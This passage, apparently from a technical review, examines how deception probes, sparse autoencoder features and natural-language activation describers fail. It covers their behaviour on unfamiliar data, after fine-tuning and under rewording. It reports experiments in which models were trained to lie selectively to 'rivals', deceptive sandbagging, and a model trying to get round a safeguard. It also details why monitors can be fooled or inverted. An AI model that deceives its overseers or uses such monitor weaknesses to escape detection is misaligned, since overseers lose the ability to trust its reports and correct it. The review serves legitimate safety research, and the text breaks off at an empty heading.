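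They also generated test data for each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which probe matched each one. The matched probe beat the original one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it was among the top three for only eight. Matching therefore helps, although a probe trained on "concealment" may not be the best detector of concealment. An overseer also has to know which kind of deception to expect, which is hard when a model's behaviour has changed unexpectedly.

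The largest gain was on a part of MASK where the model lies about facts it knows. The original probe scored 0.374 there and the best matched probe scored 0.697, which is still poor. Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore almost always contained enough information to separate the two classes, but the instruction-trained probes did not use it.

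*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes kinds of deception differently. In the AI Liar dataset, as in the training data, honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer word for word and differ only in the system prompt. Four of five instruction-trained probes scored above 0.95 on this dataset. In the Roleplaying dataset, the deception is in what the reply says, and the best probe reached only 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so model size may matter too.

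In one case from Natarajan and colleagues, a system prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing who must protect the company's reputation, if necessary by leaving things out. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The original probe flags this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions for outright lies rates it as honest. The researchers suggest that the original probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie, which would mean that it detects a departure from the expected answer rather than from the truth.

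### Two quantities that coincide in training

When a model is honest, the true answer and the answer it gives are the same. A probe trained only on honest replies could therefore be tracking either one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *aliasing* and shows that it can invert a probe's readings.

The following illustration has only two variables. Let t be +1 if the true answer to a question is yes and −1 if it is no, and let e be the same for the answer that the model emits. Suppose that the probe picks up both, with strengths a and b:

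score = a·t + b·e

In honest data, e = t, so the score is (a + b)·t. When the model lies, e = −t, so the score is (a − b)·t. If b is larger than a, questions whose true answer is yes then score lower than questions whose true answer is no. The table shows five possible probes with a + b = 3.

| a | b | Score for a true "yes", honest reply | Score for a true "yes", lie | AUROC for truth, honest replies | AUROC for truth, lies |
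|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +3 | +3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | +3 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | +3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | +3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | +3 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

All five probes give the same scores on every honest reply, so no amount of honest test data can tell them apart.

The last two rows show why an AUROC below 0.5 is not evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth. Both probes have an AUROC of 0 on lies, but the truth contributes nothing to the score when a = 0, whereas it does contribute when a = 1 and b = 2 and is outweighed by the emitted answer. In the latter case, a different probe that read only t from the same activations would rank every lie correctly. The model can also still represent the truth when the AUROC is 0.5, because the two contributions cancel when a = b.

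Reversing the sign of the score wouldn't produce a working truth detector, because it would make the readings on honest replies wrong. The overseer would already need to know which replies are lies to decide when to reverse it.

Jayabahu produced such inverted readings in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user then asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to values changes every round, so a probe cannot succeed by tracking a particular letter.

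Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test round. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including lies, but it shows that a linear probe could still recover the true value when the first probe's reading had inverted.

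Strictly speaking, the rival quantity in this game is the answer the task calls for, which matches the emitted answer as long as the model plays without errors. Two other trained models gave rivals the same value every time, whatever the truth was, and their ally-fitted probes did not invert (0.815 and 0.969). The illustration would predict this for probes that track the emitted answer, because if e is constant, b·e shifts all scores equally and their ranking depends only on t.

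Testing a deception probe only on honest conversations may not show how well it works when the model lies. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals and compared two probes, one fitted under the system prompt used in the test and the other under a different prompt. Both were perfect on the honest conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

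The evidence comes from an artificial setting, and in the main experiments the probe could be reading a copy of the value in the prompt. Jayabahu therefore had a model work out the value by comparing two numbers. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which a direct copy would not explain. But that model had been instructed to deceive, and it lied to rivals only some of the time. Three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred value failed.

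The model also may not use the truth that a probe can read from its activations. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the failures in other studies, such as the 0.374 on MASK.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides related evidence from ordinary statements. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred to the other four, but did poorly on lies that please the user and on a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a false statement is expected. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

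Aliasing also helps to connect the other two explanations. A neutral tone or an instruction to deceive can coincide with lying in the training data, just as the emitted answer can coincide with the truth. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied", when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − share of lies under the honest instruction) + share of lies under the deceptive instruction]

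In Kumar's data, the model lied in 59–71% of the examples where it was instructed to deceive. If it never lied when instructed to be honest, the instruction matched whether the model lied in about 80–86% of all examples. The training labels followed the instruction, so the remaining examples could only train the probe to ignore whether the model had lied.

### Repairs

The most direct remedy is to add training examples in which the coinciding quantities differ, as Jayabahu did. This requires known lies, which a developer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying. A developer can instead change how the training pairs are built. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe by Cundy and Gleave that is trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same system prompt and user message. The probe then can't use the instruction to distinguish the replies, though it may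 learn something about the wording of false replies instead.

Two other methods, neither of which uses examples from the new setting, are meant to keep the probe from relying on accidental features. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of these averages. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They then trained probes on each reply's position along the first three components instead of on its full activation.

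This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, but it made a few already good transfers worse and sometimes reduced performance when training and test examples came from the same dataset. The deception test sets were small, with 40 to 201 examples, and the researchers had explored several families of characters before settling on these. Because the method's coordinates come from characters the model was instructed to play, they may reflect the role a model is in rather than whether it is lying, as the Boeing case illustrates.

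In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) computed the 100 largest principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on their training dataset, Roleplaying. For each component, a language model looked at the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to hold in other settings. The researchers kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two separate runs and trained the deception probe on those alone.

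| Test dataset | Full activation | 19 selected components | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers used labelled examples from the test dataset to choose the components. It shows that a probe whose weights came only from Roleplaying could have done well on sandbagging if someone had known which components to use. The language model's descriptions closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging, the dataset that differed most from the training data. A third dataset was uninformative because the ordinary probe already did well on it.

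Results from both methods show that choosing better directions can improve transfer, at least in small models. But with only honest examples, neither method can distinguish a direction that tracks the truth from one that tracks the model's answer. An overseer who expects a known kind of deception would probably gain more from a set of labelled examples of it than from either method.

### After changes to the weights

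The probes discussed so far failed because the model met a new situation or lied in a new way. Developers also routinely change the model itself, often without retraining its probes. *Quantisation* stores the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further, often with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trained correction. QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

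Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged after 12 different model updates. Each case in the results is one combination of model, probe task, layer, update and training sample.

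| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. The harm also varied with the probe's task. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes detecting personal information, but in only 8% for those detecting unsafe requests.

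A probe can lose more of its usefulness to an overseer than a small drop in AUROC suggests. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median loss of recall at a 1% false positive rate was almost 12 percentage points.

The information itself usually survived. New probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns each new activation x′ back into an approximation of the old one:

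A·x′ ≈ x

The old probe then reads the mapped activations, A·x′. Duan reports that this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. The map corrects for a shift in the activations but does not widen the range of cases on which the probe has been tested. If fine-tuning has taught the model a new kind of deception, the repaired probe is no better equipped to detect it than the original was.

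Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that probes can also keep working after heavy retraining. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: a chat model, and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

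A rotation of 35° alone would leave the old probe with cos 35°, or about 82%, of the separation between the two groups. That doesn't necessarily change AUROC, which depends on the separation relative to the groups' spread along the probe's direction. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a measured rotation that a probe has failed. But on a second set of prompts, the probes still wrongly flagged 29–42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

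The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones containing the same alarming words. Duan used it too, for the most stable of the four probes. Whether a probe still works after fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on what it detects, so the good results for unsafe requests may not carry over to deception.

Neither study tested deception probes, and the little evidence about them is less encouraging. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) in which four models learned from automatically checked rewards but were not trained against the probe. On unfamiliar subjects, the mean AUROC of deception probes fell to 0.376, with large differences between cases. As the two-variable illustration shows, this figure alone does not show whether the models lost the information or the probes' readings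 inverted. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable.

An update to a model can change how likely deception is when a probe flags nothing, even if the probe works as well as before. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that quantising a model to four bits significantly increased how often it deceived on the DeceptionBench benchmark, although it still followed instructions coherently. If a probe's recall and false positive rate stay the same after such an update, deception is still more likely than before when the probe flags nothing, because the model deceives more often overall.

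## Sparse autoencoder features outside the data they were labelled on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives an overseer a list of labelled features. On unfamiliar data, this list can omit most of what is in the activation, miss a feature because the text is worded differently, or include a feature whose label no longer fits. Reconstruction error can reveal the omissions but is unreliable for detecting the other two faults. Monitors built on SAE features have generally performed no better on new data than ordinary probes, and sometimes worse.

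### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE starts with an *encoder*, which computes a score for every feature in the dictionary. For an activation x, the score of feature i is

aᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b)

where eᵢ is a list of learned weights and b is a learned vector, usually close to the average activation. The SAE then keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero, along with any negative ones. (Some SAEs use a threshold for each feature instead of a fixed k.) The numbers that remain, fᵢ, are the feature strengths that an overseer sees. Finally, a *decoder* rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, in proportion to their strengths:

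x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights and directions to bring x̂ as close as possible to x on the training texts. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used an SAE with about 512,000 features and k = 64 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so nearly all of the SAE's features are zero at any given token.

The features have no labels at this stage. The simplest labelling method looks only at the texts on which a feature is strongest. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) were more careful, sampling texts from every tenth of a feature's range of strengths. They marked the tokens where the feature was strongest and used these texts to generate a label. They then tested the label by having a language model predict from it alone which other texts would activate the feature.

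### What the list leaves out

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) measures how much of an activation the reconstruction misses:

FVU = |x − x̂|² ÷ |x − μ|²

Here μ is the mean activation in the training data, and |…|² is the sum of the squared entries. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean, and above 1 it does worse.

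Suppose activations have three entries and a mean of zero. In the training texts the third entry is always 0, so the SAE has learned two features, one along each of the first two axes. A familiar activation, (3, 0, 0), gives feature 1 at strength 3 and an FVU of 0. An unfamiliar one, (3, 0, 4), also gives feature 1 at strength 3. Its reconstruction is (3, 0, 0), so the FVU is 4² ÷ (3² + 4²) = 16/25, or 0.64. The overseer sees the same normal-looking display for both activations, but the display leaves out 64% of the second.

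The encoder can also activate a feature that should be inactive. Training doesn't determine feature 2's weight on the third entry, because that weight makes no difference on the training texts.

| Encoder weights for feature 2 | Display for (3, 0, 0) | Display for (3, 0, 4) | FVU for (3, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | Feature 1 at 3 | Feature 1 at 3 | 0.64 |
| (0, 1, 0.5) | Feature 1 at 3 | Feature 1 at 3, feature 2 at 2 | 0.80 |

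In the second row, the unfamiliar part of the activation makes feature 2 fire, so the overseer would see that feature's label as if the concept were present.

Real SAE dictionaries miss some concepts even on ordinary text. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding by Templeton and colleagues (2024) that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, while an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also describe *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role, so the general feature stays at zero in some texts where its concept is present. An overseer therefore can't infer from a missing or inactive feature that the model isn't using the concept.

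The gaps seem to be larger in specialised text. O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance. This suggests that most features in a general-purpose SAE represent common patterns, so it captures a specialised subject less completely. A medical SAE would presumably capture general text less completely.

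### Ignoring features when reconstruction is poor

An overseer can calculate the FVU for each activation without knowing the right answer, so a system could hide or ignore the features whenever the FVU is too high. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested such a cut-off on CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions. They amplified the SAE features active on each image and added the result to CLIP's activation, to see whether this helped CLIP classify the image. If b is close to the mean, this adds both the image's real deviation from the mean and an SAE error √FVU times as large. The error is 0.46 times the size of the deviation at an FVU of 0.21, and 1.39 times its size at an FVU of 1.93.

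They trained one SAE on three sets of images and also used it on six sets it had not seen. The cut-off in the table is the 99th percentile of FVU on the training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For images above the cut-off, the system used CLIP's original activation.

| Images | Accuracy without SAE | SAE always used | SAE used below the cut-off | Share of images below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
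| CIFAR-100 (in training) | 61.07% | 64.63% | 64.63% | 100% |
| Birds (in training) | 51.76% | 48.81% | 51.79% | 0.62% |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.09% |
| SUN | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.92% | 6.97% |
| Food | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.70% | 0.89% |
| Satellite | 31.61% | 30.76% | 31.57% | 85.52% |

The cut-off prevented nearly all the harm on the aircraft and SUN images, mostly by switching the SAE off for whole sets of images. These included the food images, where the features had helped slightly. The bird images had an average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 1.93 even though the SAE had trained on that set, so including a subject in the training data does not guarantee good reconstruction.

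The results on satellite images are a reason not to rely on low FVU. A stricter cut-off limited the SAE to the 54.2% of images with the lowest FVU, but accuracy fell to 30.39%, lower than with the SAE always on or always off. The Tiny-ImageNet figures should also be read with caution. The loosest cut-off excluded only 0.66% of images, but the reported accuracy was 1.09 percentage points lower than with no cut-off. Excluding so few images could not by itself lower accuracy that much, so the two results probably come from different settings.

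The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of an activation a particular dictionary fails to reconstruct, so a high FVU can warn an overseer that the displayed features leave out part of the activation. Detectors that measure an activation's distance from the training data, or how improbable the text is under the model, don't depend on the dictionary. A low FVU doesn't show that the feature labels are right, because the reconstruction doesn't use them.

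### Certifying a reconstruction

The missing part of an activation may or may not matter to the model's behaviour. To find out, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual and measure how well the model predicts the next token. They first record which features are active on a set of calibration texts, then derive a bound from separate test texts:

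original model's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + Δ × mismatch rate

The loss is in bits per token, and lower is better. The researchers allow only features that appeared in the calibration texts when measuring the loss with the SAE, but allow all of the SAE's features when measuring the average change in loss. The mismatch rate is the share of new inputs that activate a feature absent from the calibration texts, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The certificate also includes a margin for sampling error.

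At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms sum to 6.21 + 0.92 + 16.97 × 0.0029, or about 7.2 bits, and the margin for 10,000 test sequences raises the bound to 7.9 bits. The researchers call a certificate informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for this model. At layer 4, the bound is 26.3 bits even with unlimited test data, so the certificate for that SAE can never be informative. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2 Small.

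One example shows how poor reconstruction affects which features are displayed. The prompt states that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage, and that Mira is a violinist. It ends with "Mira is not completely", and Llama continues with "silent". With the layer-24 reconstruction, Llama still predicts "silent", and the strongest features include one that promotes the words "silent", "silence" and "quiet". With the layer-12 reconstruction, it predicts an exclamation mark, and the strongest features promote word fragments such as "isses".

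An SAE can pass the test even when using it often changes the model's output. The SAE at layer 20 passes with enough test data, but with it in place, the model's first choice for the next token matches the original model's only 36% of the time. Even at layer 30, the match is only 67%. An overseer who reads features from such an SAE is reading a description of a model that often behaves differently from the one in use.

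Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also corrupted the test texts while keeping the record of calibration features fixed. The certificate remained informative when they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when every token was random. The second result is weak evidence about the SAE. If the tokens are uniformly random, no model can predict them better than a uniform guess, so the certificate would fail even with a perfect reconstruction. The first result is more relevant, but random replacements are a crude substitute for a new subject or a failing agent.

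The certificate limits an average over many inputs from one source. To use it in new conditions, a developer needs a sample of texts from those conditions, and an overseer looking at a single strange case doesn't have one. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that the certificate doesn't cover whether individual features mean what people think they mean.

### Features that vanish when the wording changes

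A feature can disappear from the display even when the dictionary covers its concept, because only the k features with the highest scores are kept. In the three-entry illustration, suppose that k = 1 and the activation changes from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 4, 0). Feature 2 now has the highest score, so feature 1 drops to zero although its score is still 3.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this kind of loss happens when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the chance that it is still active on a paraphrase, given that it was active on the original. In a large SAE for GPT-2, features active in at least half of all cases had a mean sensitivity of 0.956, while rare features, active in 0.5% to 5% of cases, had a mean of 0.585. On another 1,712 pairs of texts not used to develop the method,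 the mean for rare features was 0.467, so they became inactive after rewording more often than they stayed active.

After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cut-off were no longer active, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. In one case, a rare feature fell from rank 128, the last place above the cut-off, to rank 155 when the sentence was reworded, although the sentence's content stayed the same.

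Showing more features made the rare ones less stable. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, the mean sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. The size of the dictionary made little difference. The extra places went to features with nearly equal scores, so small changes could reorder them. Over the same range of k, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 in the largest dictionary. A developer who chose the SAE with the best reconstruction would therefore have chosen the one whose rare features were least stable.

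The researchers then trained the SAE so that the features active on a text would still rank above competing features on its paraphrase. This raised rare-feature sensitivity on the 1,712 pairs from 0.467 to 0.555. The same training made no real difference in Gemma-2-9B (0.647 before and 0.639 after), and Qwen2.5-1.5B had little room to improve because its sensitivity was already 0.929. The size of the problem evidently depends a lot on the model.

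Some of these losses may be legitimate, because a feature that tracks a particular word should disappear when the word does. The study also measured sensitivity on activations averaged over a whole text, but the SAE was trained to reconstruct single-token activations, and an overseer would usually read it token by token. The study excluded features active in less than 0.5% of cases from its averages because there were too few examples. This group probably includes features for concealment or manipulation, like those Anthropic reported were active when a model tried to get round a safeguard.

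### Labels that fit only one collection of texts

A feature can stay active and still mislead because its label came from too narrow a range of texts. The classic demonstration predates SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) interpreted individual neurons in BERT, an early language model, by reading the sentences that activated each one most. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of song titles. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and mostly began with a date. On novels, they were about people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these collections alone would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

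To test how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four collections. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which nobody had reason to think the model used. A pattern in the texts that most activate a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction has the meaning they suggest.

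Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, so the farthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. Some directions kept part of their meaning across collections. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. Only about 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both, compared with the 3% or so expected if the two collections were unrelated.

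Later work reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently, and used a corpus that combines many kinds of text. The top examples for the neurons it examined came from at least two of these kinds. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

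SAE features are meant to be less ambiguous than neurons, so the BERT figures do not apply to them directly. But they are labelled in a similar way, which has the same weakness. O'Neill and colleagues' prediction test can show that a label fits only the strongest examples. But if the test texts come from the same collection as the labelling texts, it can't show that the label would change on another collection.

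Rare features may also have few example texts to label from. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's calibration set for Llama-3-8B contained 2.24 million tokens of English web text. Of the new inputs from the same source, 88.5% activated at least one feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in that set, and 16.3% activated at least one that had appeared fewer than ten times. Developers can label from much larger collections, but these figures suggest that the features displayed for an ordinary input will often include some with few examples.

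### Comparisons with ordinary probes

A probe can also use SAE features as its input instead of the raw activation. If each feature represented one concept, such a probe might be less likely to rely on accidental properties of its training data, and so transfer better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea with few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, cautions that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on the tasks people care about.

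Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to an overseer's in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data, and SAEs underperformed. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

Tillman and Mossing got better results for SAEs, but not under distribution shift. Their SAE probe took each feature's maximum strength over a passage and used the 1,000 features that differed most between positive and negative examples. When training and test data were alike, it detected harassment and violence better than an ordinary probe on the last token. They also tested both probes across two shifts, from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four comparisons,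 the SAE probe did worse on the new data than an ordinary probe that had performed equally well on familiar data. The loss was clearest when the language changed, possibly because some features chosen on English passages respond to English words rather than to harassment or violence.

A third method transferred more reliably. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the activation at the last token. On the new data, this method matched or beat an ordinary probe used without the added question in all four comparisons, but it requires extra computation for every passage. The test set had only 522 passages before they split it by language and format, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

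All these comparisons concern problems for which developers already had labelled examples. An SAE can also show a feature for a problem that nobody has thought to train a probe for, and probe comparisons don't measure this use. The overseer then has no known examples to check the feature's label against.

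## Written descriptions of activations and their false claims

An activation verbaliser gives an overseer sentences instead of a score or a list of labels. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, while natural language autoencoders describe activations without a question. The descriptions nearly always fit the right activation better than any other, but the text the model was reading doesn't support most of their claims. Oracles can reveal facts about models whose weights have changed, but can also miss a concept that the activations clearly contain.

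### Answering questions about activations

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the monitored model with a small trained correction. To use it, an overseer runs the monitored model on a text and stores activations from one layer. The oracle's prompt contains the number of that layer, one placeholder token for each stored activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, the system adds each stored activation, v, to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, h:

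h′ = h + |h| · v ÷ |v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at the same strength.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about the monitored model's system prompt, for instance what tone it had told the assistant to take. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. The rest asked for up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the stored activations. In each case the developer knows the correct answer, and training adjusts the oracle to make that answer more probable:

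loss = −log P(correct answer | question, activations)

All the training activations came from the original model and none from fine-tuned versions of it.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English without needing questions or answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes its two networks, both adapted from the monitored model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation at the point where a word would normally enter the network and writes a few short fragments of English. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the original activation from this description alone.

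In the first of two training stages, a language model reads the original text and writes summaries of it. The verbaliser learns to write such a summary from the activation alone, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector ĥ. With h for the original activation, and both vectors scaled to length 1, the reward for a description is

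reward = −|h − ĥ|² = −(2 − 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Descriptions that earn more than the others for the same activation become more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the writing style it learned in the first stage. Without it, the two networks could settle on a code that no person can read, because the reward does not require English. The reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions.

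Developers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the measure of reconstruction error used for SAEs. The NLAs released for openly available models reach an FVE of about 0.75 to 0.80.

### Why a false claim can cost nothing

A false sentence can earn as much reward as a true one, as an invented example shows. Suppose an activation has two entries, ignoring the scaling to length 1. The first entry is 3 whenever the text is about a university. The second is +1 if the university is Cornell and −1 if it is Berkeley. A verbaliser that cannot tell Cornell from Berkeley writes "Berkeley" for both.

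The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, in which "Berkeley" accompanies (3, 1) as often as (3, −1). Its best prediction is therefore the average, (3, 0), which has a squared error of 1 for a text about Cornell. If the verbaliser had always written "a university" instead, the prediction and error would have been the same. A description that didn't mention a university, and led to a prediction of (0, 0), would have an error of 10. The reward strongly favours mentioning a university, but it doesn't favour the true description over the false one.

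Real descriptions contain errors of this kind. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a text about a Korean language event where the winner would receive Cornell gift cards. An NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and also at Loyola Chicago. Its description got the subject and setting right but the names wrong. Fluent but invented details like these are called *confabulations*.

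*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and Turner that gives more direct evidence. They trained one NLA in the usual way and another whose first-stage examples were full of implausible claims. After the second stage, the two had almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normally trained NLA, down from 21% before the second stage.

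Šekrst and Geld conclude that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. To test a description's claims, a researcher has to intervene on the model. In one Anthropic experiment, an NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

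Even an intervention may not confirm a description's exact wording. Anthropic's NLAs described some activations as a belief that the model was being tested, and these descriptions changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

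Denamganaï tested the two abilities separately on 40 ordinary chats, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each chat, he treated the verbaliser's description as the true account and compared it with up to eight others. The reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closer in angle to the real activation won the comparison.

| Competing accounts | Comparisons won by the "true" account |
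|---|---|
| Descriptions of other chats | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same description with one, two or four claims made false | 56–64% |
| The same description with one word replaced mechanically | 48–51% |

With one false claim, the true account won 60.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%). This result is compatible with guessing, which would win 50%.

In one chat, the description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The competing account changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left everything else as it was. Changing one word like this turns the reconstructed vector by about 1.6°. But the reconstruction is already about 22° away from the real activation, and the turn is almost at right angles to that error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough at these angles, the new error is about

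√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06°

The false claim therefore adds only about 0.06° to the error, while a description of another chat adds nearly 24°. Rewording a description without changing its meaning adds 1.78° on average, so by this measure an accurate paraphrase scores worse than the original wording with a false claim in it.

The test assumes that the verbaliser's own description is true. If the original claim was false, the test compares two false claims, and even a perfect judge could only guess. NLAs make many unsupported claims, so this may have happened often, and the 60% may understate how well the method detects truth.

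Denamganaï regards the result as an upper limit on what an overseer could achieve, because the ranking used the real activation, which an overseer cannot compare with a description. But an overseer who has the chat can check whether it was about trademarks. Overseers cannot check claims about what the model intends or believes this way, so they need a verbaliser more for those claims, and the test did not include any of them.

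### How often descriptions are unsupported

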